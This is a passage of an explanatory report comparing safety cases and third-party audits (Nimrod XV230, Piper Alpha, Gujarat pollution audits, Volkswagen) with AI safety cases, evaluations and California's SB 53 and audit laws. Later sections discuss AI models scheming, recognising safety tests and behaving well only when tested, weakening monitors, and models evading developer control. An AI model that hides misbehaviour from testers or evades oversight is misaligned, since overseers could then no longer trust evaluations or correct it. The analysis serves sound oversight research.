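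A safety case also lists the known hazards, rates how likely and how serious each one is, and must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A hazard stays "open" while it still needs work. The argument must also be updated as the aircraft and its use change, because new equipment or a new kind of mission can make it false.

The people who write a safety case have to commit to a conclusion, which others can then show to be wrong. The drawback is that they know before they start which conclusion everyone is hoping for.

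### How the fire started

A pipe called the cross-feed duct carried hot air through a compartment low in the Nimrod's fuselage, next to a fuel tank. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, gave the temperature of the hot pipes as 400 degrees. Nimrod XV230 had just taken on fuel from a tanker aircraft. Some of the fuel had probably overflowed through a valve further forward, run back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through the joints and reached the duct. The first warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. Six minutes later a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no extinguisher.

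The valve and the duct were probably both working as designed, though an earlier RAF inquiry thought a leaking fuel coupling was an equally likely source of the fuel. Designers had created the danger in three steps, by fitting the duct in about 1969, an air-conditioning unit that drew on it in about 1979, and a permanent in-flight refuelling system in about 1989. A mechanic looking for broken parts would probably have found nothing wrong. Finding the danger required someone to examine how the parts could affect one another, which should be part of preparing a safety case.

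### Who wrote the case and who checked it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the work. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, which included deciding what to do about the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

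According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% "unclassified". These groups overlap, and both included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

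The project team then rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without having read any of its reports.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling system was only about half as old as the aircraft and the RAF had been flying Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a former safety regulator, repeats the review's point that, judged on its past record alone, the space shuttle Challenger could also have seemed safe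 the day before it was lost.

One warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still about four months from completion, but nobody considered what the incident meant for it.

The belief also led people to look for evidence that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for ways it was unsafe. Haddon-Cave called this archaeology, because they were digging up old design documents.

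### Errors of analysis and failures of checking

The Military Aviation Authority lists several claims in the safety case that were wrong.

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight |
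| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

At the estimated rate of one leak per million flying hours, it would take nearly 3,000 aircraft flying nonstop to produce a leak every fortnight. The estimate may have been for only one of the many couplings on each aircraft, but the Authority still considers it far too optimistic. The safety case also omitted the route that the fuel probably took, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from that valve and get back into the fuselage.

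The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have quickly corrected most of these errors of analysis, but they had little or no part in preparing the safety case. Operators at RAF Kinloss, where Nimrods were based, did not know it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

The failures of checking were different. Someone carefully reading the reports in an office could easily have believed in an extinguisher that wasn't there, but could hardly have missed that four in ten hazards were still open, even without engineering skill. Pennington, a bacteriologist who had investigated a fatal outbreak of food poisoning in Wales, saw a parallel with a butcher whose food safety plan had satisfied inspectors.

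Better checking alone would not have saved XV230. A reviewer who noticed that H73 was open would have sent it back to BAE, and somebody would still have had to inspect the duct. But the project team's "tolerable" rating was worse than no rating, because the next reader would assume the work was finished instead of seeing that the hazard was still open.

Errors of analysis and failures of checking need different remedies. To prevent errors of analysis, the people writing a safety case have to involve crews and mechanics and compare the documents with the aircraft. Whoever checks the safety case must be able to find faults and have no reason to overlook them. The Nimrod project team was a poor choice of checker because it was the customer for the safety case, wrote part of it and approved BAE's part. The organisation above it was also trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and sending the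 work back would have taken time and money. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator after the review.

It is less clear whether the safety case made things worse. XV230 would have had the same duct and valve without it. But Haddon-Cave thought such documents had become dangerous because they reassured people, and the Authority adds that a false claim about an extinguisher could discourage engineers from thinking further about fire.

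Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. He also proposed making them shorter and easier to read, and having the organisation that runs the risk produce them.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

Britain had already tried safety cases in the offshore oil industry, which had a much stronger regulator. On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, causing explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Offshore operators at the time worked under detailed rules. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp write in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that these rules encouraged companies to concentrate on complying and gave them little incentive to study the dangers of their own platforms.

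Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. He also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. The government accepted both ideas. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to run an offshore installation in British waters unless HSE has accepted its safety case.

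HSE can refuse to accept a safety case it finds unconvincing, and the operator then cannot pump oil. Nobody outside the ministry had similar power over the Nimrod project team.

The evidence that the regime reduced accidents is suggestive but has large gaps. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". This evidence came from risk figures in a limited number of safety cases, so it mainly shows that companies calculated lower risks when they had to persuade a regulator. In a survey for the same evaluation, nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Many managers complained about paperwork, and HSE put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

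Acheampong and his colleagues used a better measure, the number of oil and gas leaks from installations. Such leaks can cause another disaster like Piper Alpha, and they happen often enough to show a trend. After allowing for factors including the age, type and location of installations, the researchers found that leaks declined significantly between 1995 and 2011. Energy Voice gives the average decline as 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the 16 years.

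The news report attributes this fall to the safety case regime, but the study cannot establish that. Its data begin two years after the regulations took effect, and the regulations covered every installation, so it lacks the baseline and comparison group that Bennear's study of pollution planning laws had. Offshore safety also improved dramatically in Norway, which regulates its platforms differently, so better technology may explain part of the British decline.

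The decline was also uneven. In 2010 HSE reported that major and significant leaks had risen from 61 to 85 in a year, and the head of its offshore division told the industry that it "really must up its game", according to Hazards, a workplace safety magazine. More recent figures for deaths are better, with HSE (2022) recording none offshore in 2021 and four in ten years, but it also counted 91 leaks in 2021.

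### The argument over regulators

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and then wrote a paper against adopting safety cases in the United States. In a mailing-list message, Leveson (2014) put confirmation bias first among her reasons. The Nimrod case closely fits her description of this bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

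Wilkinson replied to Leveson in a paper with the same title as hers, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepts that the bias is real and argues that this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on a regulator who rigorously challenges each case. In his view, the Nimrod safety case was a badly flawed version of the method and so a poor basis for judging it. He also objects to Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. She gave no source for it, and North Sea data do not support it.

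Wilkinson helped develop the British regime at HSE and was the main designer of Australia's offshore regulator, so he is hardly neutral. Even so, he agrees with Leveson that there are few rigorous studies, and explains that major accidents are too rare and have too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of a safety case. His best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found that the regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, partly because some had never examined their operations so systematically before. Massachusetts factories benefited in the same way from having to study their own solvents.

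His reply is convincing about the Nimrod, where nobody independent challenged the safety case. But it also implies that safety cases are only as good as the people who review them. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose article the Military Aviation Authority summarises, warned that organisations train people to write safety cases but neglect the separate skill of criticising them. A former railway inspector told another British inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. California's workplace inspectors had much the same problem with written safety programs.

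In 2009, US officials approved an oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico in which BP listed walruses and sea otters among the wildlife at risk, though neither lives there, and named as an expert contact a scientist who had died in 2005. The next year, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers, and BP struggled for months to stop a spill far smaller than it had claimed it could handle. In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the American sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans fantasy documents. Organisations write them for disasters they have little experience of handling, such as a huge spill in open water, and use them to convince the public, and often themselves, that they have the danger under control. Even an unworkable plan can convince people, because hardly anyone tries to carry it out until the disaster happens.

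### Safety cases for AI models

AI companies also have to plan for disasters that nobody has experienced, and researchers have looked to safety cases for help. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with practice in older industries, where engineers start the case at the beginning of a system's development and maintain it until they retire the system. A developer that waits to start the case until a model is ready for release will find it expensive to change anything. Kelly called the usual result an "apologetic" safety case, written to explain why a known defect is acceptable.

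Google DeepMind published one of the best-known AI safety cases in 2025. The claim was that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The argument was that a model must be able to get around oversight and understand its own situation to scheme successfully. The evidence was that the leading models of the time did not reach worrying levels on tests of either ability.

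The argument is easy to attack, which is a virtue in a safety case. A critic can ask whether the tests were hard enough, whether a model might do better in real use than in a test, or whether scheming could succeed with less ability than the argument assumes. The argument also goes out of date quickly. The Nimrod's record became less relevant over decades, each time engineers added equipment, while a test showing that a model lacks an ability may not hold for the next model a few months later.

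*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside attempt to examine this argument using Assurance 2.0, a published method for assessing safety cases. The reviewers start from a concern close to Leveson's, that confirmation bias and conflicts of interest can weaken cases that developers write themselves. Like Wilkinson, they see outside review as a remedy, but they had no power to make DeepMind change the case or hold back a model.

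In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot risk report, which, like a safety case, uses evidence to support a conclusion about danger. The company examined whether its models might sabotage its work or its safeguards, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning. This was a much better check than the Nimrod's safety case received, because METR read the document and published its disagreements. However, the main model in the report, Claude Opus 4, had been on sale since May. A rejection by METR would have embarrassed Anthropic but would not have required it to withdraw anything.

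An oil company needs HSE to accept its safety case, but no outsider has a similar veto over a frontier AI developer's safety documents. SB 53 does not require the state to accept the developer's argument before a release. The European Union's rules on accepting risk come somewhat closer to such a requirement. A government may still have other legal grounds for stopping a release.

Giving a regulator that power would be easier than copying the offshore regime's inspections. HSE's inspectors can visit a platform and compare it with its safety case, and a mechanic could have opened a panel on a Nimrod to look for the extinguisher. To check an AI model in the same way, a reviewer would have to rerun the tests and perhaps design harder ones. That requires access to the model, which the company controls, and a reliable way to tell good tests from bad ones, which the field still largely lacks.

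## Pollution audits in Gujarat and safety tests of AI models

An outside test of an AI model protects people only if its result is true and affects a decision. Both conditions can fail even when the law requires the test. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories were required to have outside auditors measure their pollution every year. For more than a decade, the auditors' figures were often false and the regulator made little use of them. An experiment there is probably the best evidence on how to get testers to report truthfully.

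### Auditors chosen by the factory

Gujarat's High Court created the audits in 1996 because government inspections were not keeping factories within pollution limits. An audit firm visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards that the court included. The Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

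But the factories still chose and paid the auditors. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Factories that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The Board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, so it only skimmed them. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), a group of factory owners sued in 2005 to end the scheme, complaining that the Board had never acted on the reports. In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the Board to follow up on them.

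### The experiment

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the Board on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

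Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose figures that would pass without raising suspicion.

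Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new rules reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who faced no rechecks could take a higher fee and keep filing inaccurate reports. If auditors were rechecked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them work.

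### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules, a 28% cut according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest factories accounted for the fall, most of which was in water pollution. Under the old rules, 57% of readings were within the legal limits. The share was less than three percentage points higher under the new rules, a difference that could be due to chance.

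The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit therefore put a very dirty factory at serious risk of these penalties, but not a factory slightly over the limit.

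The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in the auditors' reports. A few factories with extreme readings under the old rules account for part of the fall, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same factories had broken the limits before. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

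### Products that recognise a test

A recheck can expose an auditor who misreports a reading, but even an accurate reading may not reflect a factory's usual pollution. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance under both sets of rules, so a factory could run its pollution controls during the visit and switch them off afterwards.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had installed software in nearly half a million diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Even honest official testers could have passed these cars. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference between test and road emissions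 by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

An AI model may recognise a test and, though nobody programmed it to, give the answers its testers expect instead of acting as it would in daily use. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

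The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

Developers' own tests also suggest that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation (quoted in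 Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026).

### What a pass is worth

The 96% figure makes a good result on the institute's tests harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 cheated on them. A model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, and it may behave the same even if it does.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test tasks, the testers will see it misbehave about twice. In 1,000 real tasks where it suspects nothing, it will misbehave about 50 times. This is a worst case, and the gap would be smaller if the model also suspected a test during many of its real tasks. But a tester who sees two failures can't tell whether the model is nearly harmless or behaving well for the test.

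If a model helps with a cyberattack during a test, it can clearly do so, and testers have no reason to think it was pretending. A required evaluation therefore keeps most of its value when it finds a danger. It is less reliable when it finds none, which is the result a developer needs if it wants to release the model.

Gujarat's remedies would not solve this problem. A second evaluator who repeated a fifth of the tests would catch a first evaluator who lied about the results, but the model could recognise both sets of tests and behave well in each. More realistic tests should help, since a model can recognise a test by its inconsistencies, but developers will have to keep improving the tests as models get better at recognising them.

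Volkswagen's cars failed emissions tests on the road, and the equivalent check for an AI model is to monitor it in real use. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them, as well as giving them fixed tests. A company that does this before selling a model may learn things that tests would miss. It also takes some risk, because its staff are using a model that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

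Monitoring has limits too. Companies typically use one advanced model to review another's actions and written reasoning, but the AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The institute's own method for spotting models that cheat in its tests may miss some cases, so it treats its counts as a minimum. It had examined threats to oversight more broadly, including threats to audits before release, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which draws on 25 interviews with experts.

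Evaluations still have some value. Tests of what a model can do are probably less vulnerable than tests of how it tends to behave, because a model only has to behave well during a behavior test to fool it, but would have to hide an ability to fool a capability test. But a law that only requires a developer to run an evaluation can't ensure that the result describes the model people will use.

### Whether anything depends on the result

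Another experiment in Surat shows that the consequences of a measurement can matter a lot. According to J-PAL, 344 factories were adopting devices that send live readings of the particles in their smoke. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to an emissions market, in which factories need permits for what they emit, so extra pollution costs them money. These factories cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the others, which stayed under the ordinary rules. The monitoring devices can't explain the difference, because both groups were supposed to install them.

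Extra inspections did much less when they were poorly targeted. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the same researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat factories and had inspectors make the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. A 2014 version of the paper estimates that the average inspection in this group cost a factory about half as much as an ordinary one, because random visits were less likely to find the extreme polluters that the Board punished. Being inspected more often gave factories little reason to change if the Board was unlikely to punish them.

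Publishing a result can also have consequences, but perhaps only if someone with power reads it. In neighbouring Maharashtra, regulators rate large factories from one to five stars for pollution and put the ratings online. According to J-PAL, pilot results suggest that a public rating makes a factory more likely to receive a legally actionable letter from the regulator, so publicity seems to have worked partly by prompting the regulator to act.

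AI developers publish many test results, and SB 53 requires some disclosure. A published result may persuade a customer to wait or a journalist to ask questions. But if nobody has decided in advance which result would stop a release, the company can publish a worrying score and release the model the same day.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A poor result in a test of those filters therefore keeps a product off the market. The pause stops most people from misusing the new models, whereas a published score might only have warned the public about weak filters.

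The pause also gives the company a stronger reason to want a good result, because every month of delay loses it sales. There was a similar incentive in Gujarat, where the auditors' figures clustered just below the limit because a higher figure could have brought a penalty. An independent tester is therefore more important when a test decides whether a model is released than when the result only goes into a report. But Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough, and it could end the pause at any time.

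Amodei had already argued that companies should not make that decision themselves. In a June 2026 essay that California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if it fails high safety standards. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His proposal would satisfy the second condition much better than publication does, but whether it satisfied the first would depend on who chose the outsiders.

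### California's laws on AI auditors

California's legislators had repeatedly considered making AI companies hire auditors. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to pay for an annual outside audit, with the results going to the state's Attorney General. The legislature dropped that requirement, and audit duties were also removed from several other AI bills. Industry groups objected that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", without common standards for audits or auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could carry out audits and how.

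Two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 start to supply those rules. Neither requires a developer to have its models tested.

SB 813 allows California to recognise expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for recognition and the procedures for withdrawing it (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The organisations must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to report what they found in any particular model.

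If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system against a recognised standard is still relevant, though it doesn't settle the case. Careful developers may want an audit for this reason, as may careless ones that can find a lenient auditor.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors, those who check the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out these audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor must give the company a report on any failings, ways to fix them, and gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The agency can deregister auditors who break the rules, but it must refer complaints about licensed accountants to their own board.

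The duty to list gaps in access is useful because a reader who learns, for example, that an auditor never saw the model's most important tests can give the audit less weight. But the law requires the auditor to send the report only to the company, so the people who most need this information may never see it.

### Who picks the verifier

| | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's experiment | California's 2026 laws |
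|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The AI company |
| Who pays | The factory | A common fund | The AI company |
| Can pay depend on the result? | In practice, yes | No, only on accuracy | SB 813 forbids it |
| Does anyone recheck the work? | Hardly ever | Yes, a fifth of readings | Neither law requires it |
| Who must receive the report | Factory and regulator | Factory and regulator | AB 1405 requires only the company |

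California's arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old rules than to the experiment. SB 813 lets a verifier accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors with interests that could impair their independence, but reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest.

The ban on paying for a particular result is sensible, but it doesn't remove the main incentive in Gujarat, which was the hope of more work. An auditor can charge a fixed fee and still know that a harsh report may lose the client. Gujarat made factories change auditors after three years, but neither California law has such a limit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept a job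 with the company only while they are working on its audit.

AI auditors may behave better than Gujarat's did, because they will have a few famous clients and one exposed falsehood could ruin them. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but note that this has not been enough by itself to keep reports reliable in the United States. They think the underlying conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits.

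Some of Gujarat's reforms would also be harder to copy in AI. Random assignment is easier with dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories than with a handful of AI developers and few qualified evaluators. An evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems. For work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

A common fund looks more practical. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments should pay evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer for money. A draft bill in Congress would instead require large developers to retain a licensed verifier and would let a federal centre refer problems to the Attorney General. This would give the results more force, but the developer would still hire the verifier.

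California's agency could improve its scheme without waiting for Congress. Both laws leave detailed standards for auditors to the agency, and AB 1405 expressly lets it adopt more rules on their independence. For instance, it could try to require companies to change auditors every few years. Rechecks would be harder to arrange, because neither law gives the state a right to access the models.

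## California's SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It gives AI companies less choice than California's 2026 audit laws, which don't require them to hire an auditor. Most of its duties, as set out in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are to write something and then publish it or send it to the state. The two important exceptions are that a large developer must follow the safety framework it has published, and that no frontier developer may punish certain employees for warning about danger.

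### Who has to comply

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a safety framework, so a start-up that has raised billions but has almost no revenue does not need one, however capable its model is.

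Nearly every duty depends on the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
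- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude large losses that build up over many smaller incidents. A model that carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

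The duties score very differently on the four working questions.

| Duty | An act beyond writing? | Can it be judged inadequate? | Who can check and intervene? | Would a breach make harm more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | No | Barely | Attorney general | Not by itself |
| Follow the framework | Yes, if it promises any | Yes, against the company's own promises | Attorney general | Often |
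| Publish a report with each new model | No | Mostly for missing items | Attorney general | Rarely |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | No | Barely | Attorney general | Rarely |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Mostly for lateness | Attorney general; police or another authority if danger is imminent | Sometimes, for later victims |
| Make no false statements about risk | No | Yes | Attorney general | Sometimes |
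| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Courts, if the employee sues | Often |

Only the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. The penalty section covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report with each model, report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

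### Following one's own framework

The official digest of SB 53 describes a duty to write, implement and publish a framework. The section itself adds "comply with", and most of the Act's protection comes from those two words. Without them, a company could publish a good framework and then largely ignore it.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews those mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill described it as requiring developers to explain "whether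 and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

How much the duty protects people therefore depends on what the company has promised. If the company wrote in its framework that staff will disconnect the test network from the internet before they test a model's hacking skills, staff have to do so, and the attorney general can sue if they don't. If it wrote only that staff will consider appropriate safeguards, a short meeting may be enough to comply.

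Like a developer under SB 53, a meat plant must keep to limits it sets itself, but inspectors can reject the plant's plan, and it may not ship contaminated meat even if the plan allows it. SB 53 has neither safeguard, and no agency can add minimum standards later. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general write regulations, but Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Those recommendations cover which models and companies the Act should apply to, not what developers should promise in their frameworks.

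A company can also change its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Act does not require advance notice, so a company might decide on 1 March to drop a safeguard, release a model without it on 2 March, and publish the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the published version until a new one replaced it. That seems the better reading, since a promise that a company can withdraw in private gives the public little assurance, but the Act's wording leaves the question open. Even under that reading, the company could publish the new version on 1 March and release the model the next day.

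The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is small for companies of this size. Even for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, it equals about 18 hours of sales. If installing a promised safeguard delayed a release by a week and lost such a company more than about a tenth of that week's sales, paying the fine would be cheaper. The Act doesn't define how to count violations, so a court might find several in one release. A company would also suffer bad publicity, which may well worry it more than the fine.

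The duty may discourage precise promises, because a careful company that makes ten of them can break any one, while a company that makes two vague promises is fairly safe. A lawyer would probably suggest cutting the precise ones. Publicity creates the opposite pressure, since journalists, customers and rivals can compare frameworks and read the justification for each change. Comparing each company's promises before and after January 2026 would help show which pressure is stronger.

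### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken its own safety framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models in that category, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

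OpenAI replied that it had complied. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report published with the model, which explained the intended meaning. It also believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

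The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

Who was right depends on the exact wording of the framework and on a property that nobody can measure well. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the test for whether it applied, and judged the result.

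Two parts of the Act would make OpenAI's reply harder to defend in court. First, the good-faith exception covers false statements, not failures to follow a framework. A company that honestly misread its own framework could still have broken the law, though a court might set a lower penalty. Second, if the explanation in the safety report changed what the framework required, that change may have been a material modification, which a company must justify and publish in the framework itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule for frameworks would give companies a reason to write clearly, although some would respond by writing less.

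When Nolan asked the California attorney general's office about the allegation, it said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The allegation has apparently had no public result since.

### Whether evidence is enough

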